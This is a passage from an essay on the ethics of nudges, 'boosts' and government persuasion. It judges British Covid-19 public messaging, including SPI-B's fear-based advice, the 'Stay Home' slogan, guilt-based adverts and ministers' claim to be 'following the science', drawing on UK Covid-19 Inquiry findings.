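His record shows that a government can do both. It is weaker evidence that nudges never displace anything, because there is little record of taxes that ministers never proposed. The carbon tax experiments are some evidence against him, although they found that support fell among participants, not that a government dropped a tax. List and colleagues' figures show how much a country would lose if its government chose a nudge over a tax, but not how often governments make that choice.

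Nudges may also be all that is politically possible. Harford notes that one of the first policies Andy Burnham announced as British prime minister was a cut in the tax on electricity bills. Cancelling a letter about saving energy would not have made an 11% electricity tax more popular. Harford suggests that ministers spend their limited attention on major reforms and leave nudges to officials, which would address much of Chater and Loewenstein's worry. The agency can help by saying how small the effect of its campaign is likely to be.

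### Teaching people to judge for themselves

In 2017 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff set out an alternative to nudges called "boosts". A nudge changes the situation in which people choose, whereas a boost improves their ability to make their own decisions by giving them a skill they can use elsewhere. If a cafeteria has nudged its customers by moving the fruit, they will probably return to their old choices when it moves the fruit back, but someone who has learned to read a nutrition label can still read one in another shop.

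The flu agency could teach people to ask "half of what?" when they hear that a vaccine "halves the risk". People who learn this can use the same question to judge a cancer test, a newspaper story or the agency's next letter.

Boosts have moral advantages. People have to cooperate to learn a skill, so it is hard to boost them without their knowledge, and they can use the skill for ends the teacher did not choose. Boosts therefore suit cases where officials don't know what people want or where people have reason to distrust officials. They also answer Waldron's complaint that a default leaves him no better at choosing. But a lesson can be as slanted as any other message. An agency that taught people to spot exaggeration only in anti-vaccine leaflets would be using a boost to protect its own claims from scrutiny.

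The practical disadvantage is that learning takes time and effort. People who are already confident with numbers may learn most, while those who work long hours may never open the lesson. Someone who fully understands the risk may still refuse the vaccine or forget to book it, and a reminder will do more for a person who only forgot.

A boost may also look like a failure if the agency counts only this winter's vaccinations. Suppose a lesson raises uptake by half a percentage point for five winters, while a letter raises it by 1.4 points for one. The lesson adds 250,000 vaccinations in total and the letter 140,000, but sending an equally effective letter every year would produce 700,000. On vaccinations alone, the agency should keep sending the letter. It would have reason to choose the lesson only if it valued people's ability to judge evidence for its own sake, or for the other decisions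 that ability improves.

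## A case judged: British government messages during Covid-19

On 23 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a national lockdown to about 27 million television viewers and told people to stay at home, protect the National Health Service (NHS) and save lives. Over the next two years his government repeated that slogan, ran adverts that critics found frightening, and told the public it was "following the science". Behavioural scientists only gave advice. Ministers took the decisions, and communications staff and advertising agencies produced the campaigns, often without asking the scientists. Some critics nevertheless describe all this as a single programme of psychological manipulation designed by behavioural scientists.

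Most of the evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett.

### What the behavioural scientists advised

The Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Behaviours (SPI-B) reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers. Its members included psychologists such as James Rubin, its chair, and Stephen Reicher. SPI-B was already advising on how to introduce and explain restrictions in *Insights on combined behavioural and social interventions, 4 March 2020* (2020). A summary of its early advice, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), lists good government communication and raising people's perception of risk among things that might help people follow the measures. It also warns that long isolation would cause economic and practical problems.

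On 20 March SAGE asked SPI-B how well people were following the measures and how to get more people to follow them. On the first question, SPI-B (2025) reported that between 37% and 54% of the vulnerable people asked to shield themselves were still seeing friends or relatives from other households, though it admitted that the data "were not ideal".

The second answer, SPI-B's *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020), contains the sentence that critics quote most. SPI-B wrote that many people still did not feel "sufficiently personally threatened", perhaps because few people of their age or background were dying. It advised raising the sense of threat among "those who are complacent, using hard-hitting emotional messaging", but said such messages would work only if they also told people how to reduce the danger.

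This was one of ten options for getting the general public to keep their distance. SPI-B rated each on six criteria, three of which appear here.

| Option | Effectiveness | Side effects | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give clear, precise guidance | High with other options | Positive | Uncertain |
| Increase the sense of personal threat | High with other options | Could be negative | Uncertain |
| Increase the sense of responsibility to others | High with other options | Positive | Uncertain |
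| Present protective actions positively | High with other options | Positive | Uncertain |
| Tailor messages to different people | High with other options | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Encourage social approval | Could be high | Positive | Uncertain |
| Consider legal compulsion | Could be high if accepted and enforced | Could be negative | Could be negative |
| Consider social disapproval | Could be high with other measures | Could be negative | Could be negative |
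| Build up community support | High | Positive | Positive |
| Give financial and material help | High | Positive | Positive |

SPI-B gave threatening messages the same ratings as messages about responsibility on every criterion except side effects, where threatening messages rated worse. It did not explain what harm they might cause, though it did say that social disapproval could lead to victimisation and scapegoating. The ratings alone would favour appealing to responsibility first, but SPI-B wanted the options to work together and thought some people would respond more to personal risk than to duty.

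The six criteria did not include honesty or whether people would object to a method if they knew about it. The closest criterion was acceptability, and SPI-B rated the acceptability of threatening messages "high" without citing any research that had asked the public.

The evidence for raising the sense of threat was also thin. SPI-B cited a study from Hong Kong in which people who understood the risk well were more likely to keep their distance, which supports informing people more than frightening them. Two members had drafted the paper in a hurry, with comments from nine others. They warned that much of their evidence was very recent and that the paper had received little scrutiny.

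A further problem is that some of the people called "complacent" may have judged their own risk correctly. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying if infected. They would have been right to think the danger to themselves was small, and a message that changed their mind would have made their belief less accurate. The danger to other people was much greater. If each infected person infected 2.5 others and nothing slowed the spread, one infection would lead to about 160 more in five rounds, and to one or two deaths if 1% of those people died. An agency could therefore give this young adult a strong and honest reason to stay at home, but that reason would be the danger to others, as in SPI-B's third option.

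### Who wrote the messages

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) attributes the "Stay Home" message to Lee Cain, Johnson's director of communications, a small group of political advisers and an outside creative agency, with oversight from the Cabinet Office. NHS England had no part in writing the slogan, although it was about protecting the NHS. The Independent's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives* (2026) credits Cabinet Office officials with the message, but Hallett's account is more detailed and rests on Cain's own evidence.

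SPI-B's paper is dated the day before Johnson's address, and SAGE was due to discuss it on the day of the address. Rubin told the Inquiry that SPI-B as a group had no particular involvement in specific campaigns, though some members had been involved as individuals. He thought the slogan was "clever".

In May 2020 the government replaced its "Stay Home" slogan in England with "Stay Alert, Control the Virus, Save Lives". SPI-B had given general advice on messages in April, but the government did not consult it about the new slogan, and some members thought the slogan broke basic principles they had recommended. David Halpern, who ran the Behavioural Insights Team, complained that the slogan provoked "fear and anxiety" without telling people what to do. When SPI-B wrote guidance for future campaigns, a government communications official told Rubin that probably nobody would read it.

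The Welsh Government did involve behavioural advisers in its "Keep Wales Safe" campaign, which it also tested with focus groups and polls. Hallett judged the campaign effective. The campaign suggests that behavioural scientists can help write a public message without making it more frightening.

SPI-B's advice may have influenced the adverts even though its members did not write them, because someone in government may have read the March paper and passed the idea on. Rubin's statement also does not cover every behavioural scientist who worked for the government. The Behavioural Insights Team, for example, did research for the health department during the pandemic.

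### The argument over fear

In January 2021 a group of psychologists and therapists led by Gary Sidley, a retired NHS clinical psychologist, complained to the British Psychological Society about the government's methods. They argued that the government was covertly trying to change behaviour through fear, shame and peer pressure, that the public had not consented to this, and that frightening people could harm their health. The sentence about "hard-hitting emotional messaging" became their best-known piece of evidence.

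The advisers could reply that critics had taken one sentence from a paper that mostly recommended other things, including clear instructions, financial help and support from neighbours. They could also say that they had asked the government to explain the reasons for its guidance, and that they had not written the adverts.

Both sides are partly right. SPI-B did recommend making some people feel more threatened, so nobody can fairly claim that it recommended only trust and support. But critics would need more evidence to show that the paper's recommendation led to any particular campaign.

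Ministers had their own reasons to use fear. In December 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, discussed with an adviser how to present a new variant, and wrote that they would "frighten the pants off everyone". The Daily Telegraph published the messages in 2023. They show that a senior minister wanted to frighten people, but not that he planned to do it with false information. The new variant, later called Alpha, did spread more easily.

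The government's messages were also often too reassuring. On 19 March 2020 Johnson said the country could "turn the tide" within 12 weeks. As Hallett points out, the last legal restrictions in England ended 101 weeks later. In July 2020 Johnson hoped for a more significant return to normality by Christmas, and in August the government paid part of the bill for people who ate in restaurants. Cain thought the restaurant scheme gave people the impression that Covid was over. A government with a consistent plan to keep the public afraid would be very unlikely to do these things.

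### The stay-at-home slogan

"Stay Home" was mainly an instruction. It came with two reasons, protecting the NHS and saving lives, so it was closer to rational persuasion than to a nudge. It also appealed to people's affection for the NHS, but that feeling suited the situation. In *Module 3 Report*, her statement on the Inquiry's healthcare findings, Hallett said the health systems "came close to collapse". Cain's method was to choose a priority, simplify it and repeat it. The government was mostly repeating an instruction, so the repetition was less likely to make a doubtful claim seem true.

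The government's messages also had a strong justification. They asked people to protect others as well as themselves, so the government did not have to rely on paternalism. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* rejects the criticism that the lockdown of March 2020 was wrong, although it finds that earlier action might have made it shorter or unnecessary. If the lockdown was justified, the government had good reason to tell everyone about it in memorable words.

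The slogan worked less well as a description of the rules. The regulations in force from 26 March allowed people to leave home if they had a reasonable excuse. The government put guidance on its website and mentioned it in a letter to every household, but did little else to publicise the exceptions. Cain told the Inquiry that explaining every detail in the main campaign would have weakened the message.

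He was probably right about every detail, but two exceptions mattered far more than the rest: people could still go to hospital in an emergency, and victims of domestic abuse could still leave home. Leaving these out went beyond fair simplification, because someone with chest pain who didn't know about the hospital exception might stay at home when they needed emergency care.

The government had the authority to issue the instruction, since it was elected and responsible for public health. It was also open about who was speaking and what it wanted. But it used the NHS's name without asking the people who ran it, who could have pointed out the risk. Simon Stevens, then head of NHS England, worried at the time that talk of protecting the NHS would make people put off treatment for cancer or heart disease.

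In a poll that Cain cited, 94% of the public had seen and understood the slogan. Hallett concluded that it succeeded in getting as many people as possible to comply. That may be too generous, because a poll about understanding cannot separate the slogan's effect from that of the law, the closed shops or the news from hospitals. SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020), dated 1 April, describes adherence as high, but all of these influences were present by then.

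The harm is just as hard to measure. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's healthcare report, *Module 3 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the slogan "may have, inadvertently, sent the message that healthcare was closed", contributing to a fall in attendances even for heart attacks. The Independent reported, without the "may have", that the messaging had deterred people from seeking care.

The Inquiry's caution is justified, because people had other reasons to stay away from hospitals. Amanda Provis told the Inquiry that her mother thought she might only have bad flu and was afraid of catching Covid if she went to hospital. Her mother died the next day. A slogan that never mentioned the NHS might not have persuaded her to go.

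The Treasury found another sign that people were doing more than the rules required. Building work could continue during the lockdown, but 56% of construction workers were not working by May 2020. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, thought the message had been "slightly lost". Some of those workers may have stayed away for other reasons, such as a lack of materials.

The government began to publicise the exception for victims of abuse on 11 April. On 25 April, more than a month after Johnson's address, NHS England launched a campaign to bring other patients back. Either could have started sooner without changing the main slogan.

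The slogan was therefore justified when Johnson first used it, but the government was wrong to leave it uncorrected for so long. The government could foresee the danger, and a second message about emergencies would have been easy to issue, so this judgement does not depend on knowing how many people died because they stayed at home. It is unclear whether mentioning emergencies in the slogan itself would have reduced compliance, because finding out would require a trial of both versions.

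### The frightening adverts

The adverts differed too much to be judged as a group. Posters in England in January 2021 showed seriously ill patients in oxygen masks and challenged readers to look the patients in the eyes and say they were keeping to the rules. The posters relied at least as much on guilt as on fear.

In November 2020 the Northern Ireland Executive showed a television advert, mostly in black and white, in which blue vapour spread between friends as they talked. A voice told viewers that one friend had the virus, and that they might now have it too and would take it home without knowing. It asked them to limit their contact with others.

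Neither is as bad as version C, the flu film that gave a false death rate, because Covid did put people in oxygen masks, and people without symptoms could infect their friends. On Noggle's account, a frightening message is not manipulative if the fear suits the danger, and the Northern Irish advert comes close to meeting that standard. Viewers had good reason to fear infecting a grandparent, but those who were young and healthy had no good reason to conclude that they would probably die themselves, and the advert did not tell them so.

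The posters are harder to defend because they went to everybody, including people who had followed every rule and had no reason to feel guilty. They also did not address why somebody might have broken a rule. A cleaner who could not afford to lose a week's wages needed sick pay more than a reminder of what the virus could do, and SPI-B had rated financial help better than threats on both side effects and equity. The posters were probably manipulative towards both groups if their makers expected the guilt and used it anyway.

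Hancock's message raises a different doubt, about why he chose to talk about the variant. If he did so only because it would scare people, he was manipulating them on Klenk's account, even if everything he said was true. He was not manipulating them if he thought the variant was a good reason for caution and also expected it to frighten people. One private message is not enough to show what his reasons were.

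Saving lives in a pandemic is a strong enough reason to excuse some manipulation, and most of the people at risk were not the people the adverts targeted. It is much harder to show that the adverts were likely to work, or that less wrongful methods would not have been enough. SPI-B's own ratings suggested several alternatives. By 1 April 2020 SPI-B was also reporting high adherence, so officials who wanted to frighten people later could not simply rely on advice written before the first lockdown.

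Critics who called the methods covert were only half right. Anyone could see that the adverts came from the government and were meant to change behaviour, but the strategy behind them was harder to see. The Inquiry's copy of the March paper, *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), bears a warning not to share it outside the government and SAGE. The government later published the paper, so critics could quote it.

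Publishing afterwards is better than secrecy, but to pass the publicity test the government had to be willing to defend the method while using it. It could have told young adults that it wanted them to think about the people they might infect, but it could hardly have said that it wanted them to feel in more danger than they were.

An elected government has the authority to warn people about an epidemic, but less when its own record is at issue. The posters suggested that patients' lives depended on whether the public bent the rules. That was partly true, but deaths also depended on when ministers acted. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". A campaign that makes people blame one another may also protect ministers from blame, whether or not anyone planned it.

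Nobody can say with much confidence what the adverts achieved, because they ran alongside legal restrictions and constant news about deaths. SPI-B's rating of "high" effectiveness was a quick judgement, not a measurement. The government could have tested the adverts by showing different ones in different areas and comparing how much people mixed, how anxious they were and how accurately they judged their own risk.

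Any loss of trust is just as hard to trace, because the government gave people other reasons to distrust it. In December 2021, after reports of parties in Downing Street during lockdown, 46% of people in a YouGov survey said they were unlikely to follow new restrictions on Christmas gatherings. About a fifth of those people gave the government's rule-breaking as a reason. Confidence in the government in England had also fallen in May 2020, when news broke that Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings had travelled to Durham during lockdown.

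The adverts may also have missed a chance to give more useful advice about ventilation. SAGE endorsed the importance of good ventilation on 23 July 2020, and Halpern's team had evidence that people did not realise how much safer it was to meet outdoors or open a window. Halpern argued unsuccessfully for adding "air" to the slogan "Hands, Face, Space", and the government did not add "Fresh Air" until March 2021. Hallett criticised the Northern Irish advert, which showed the virus hanging in a room, for not sufficiently stressing ventilation.

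The Northern Irish advert was a defensible warning, but it left out useful advice. No one has adequately justified the use of guilt in the English posters, though there is too little evidence to conclude that the posters did more harm than good.

### The claim to follow the science

When ministers said they were "following the science", they were using the public's trust in scientists to win support for their own decisions. The phrase had some truth to it, since ministers did receive scientific advice and often acted on it. But people who heard it repeatedly could easily conclude that scientists had made the decisions.

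According to the extract from the Inquiry's report in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), repeated use of the phrase and secrecy about economic and social advice together gave "a misleading impression" that ministers were acting solely on advice from SAGE. The government had published SAGE's papers since May 2020 but not most of the other advice that ministers used, which made the scientific advice look more decisive than it was.

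Economic considerations strongly influenced the easing of restrictions in England in the summer of 2020. In September the Treasury prepared a briefing for the chancellor on a possible "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to slow the virus. The Treasury called the idea "catastrophic" and advised pushing back strongly, but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker. The public could not judge that argument because they did not know ministers were relying on it.

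Ministers were entitled to consider the economy, and weighing jobs against infections was their responsibility, not the scientists'. The phrase made them seem less responsible for their choices than they were. Nicola Sturgeon, then first minister of Scotland, described her position more accurately when she said that "the buck for these difficult decisions stops here".

The daily press conferences could have added to the confusion, because England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, usually stood beside a minister. Cain said the public trusted the two advisers more because they were not political. Anthony Costello, a professor of global health, asked whether they should have appeared separately from ministers. Hallett thought the benefit of hearing directly from experts outweighed the risk to their independence. She noted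 that both men resisted pressure to appear on 25 May 2020, soon after Cummings defended his trip. Vallance wrote in his diary that appearing would "undermine our credibility".

That seems right. When a politician invokes "the science", people have to guess which scientists agreed and about what. They can hear what experts think if the experts explain the evidence in their own words.

The Inquiry's report concluded that the misleading impression the phrase gave may also have contributed to the threats and abuse that some scientists suffered. In her statement on the report, Hallett went further and said that the abuse resulted from it. The report's more cautious claim is easier to defend, since some people would have threatened scientists over lockdowns whatever ministers said.

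Even without that harm, the phrase had no good justification. It did not help anyone avoid infection, and ministers could have said just as briefly, "Scientists have advised us on the virus, and we have weighed that against the damage to jobs and schools." They could not have defended the phrase openly, because explaining honestly how they reached their decisions would have shown that it was misleading. Of the three messages, this one can be condemned with the most confidence.

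Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice in future emergencies, unless there is a good reason not to, such as national security or someone's safety. In its response, the UK Government (2026) admitted that its predecessor had failed to give "clear, unequivocal public health messaging" or to turn scientific advice into policy transparently. It broadly accepted her recommendations and said it would try to publish SAGE's advice as soon as practicable.

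But it also kept a wide exception. It said that publishing advice might not be appropriate if this could lead to "unintended or harmful outcomes", and that ministers should consider public opinion when deciding. Hallett's list of exceptions, which was not meant to be complete, did not include public opinion. Ministers could use the wide exception to withhold advice because they expected people to misunderstand it, as the agency does in version D, or to understand it and disagree with them.
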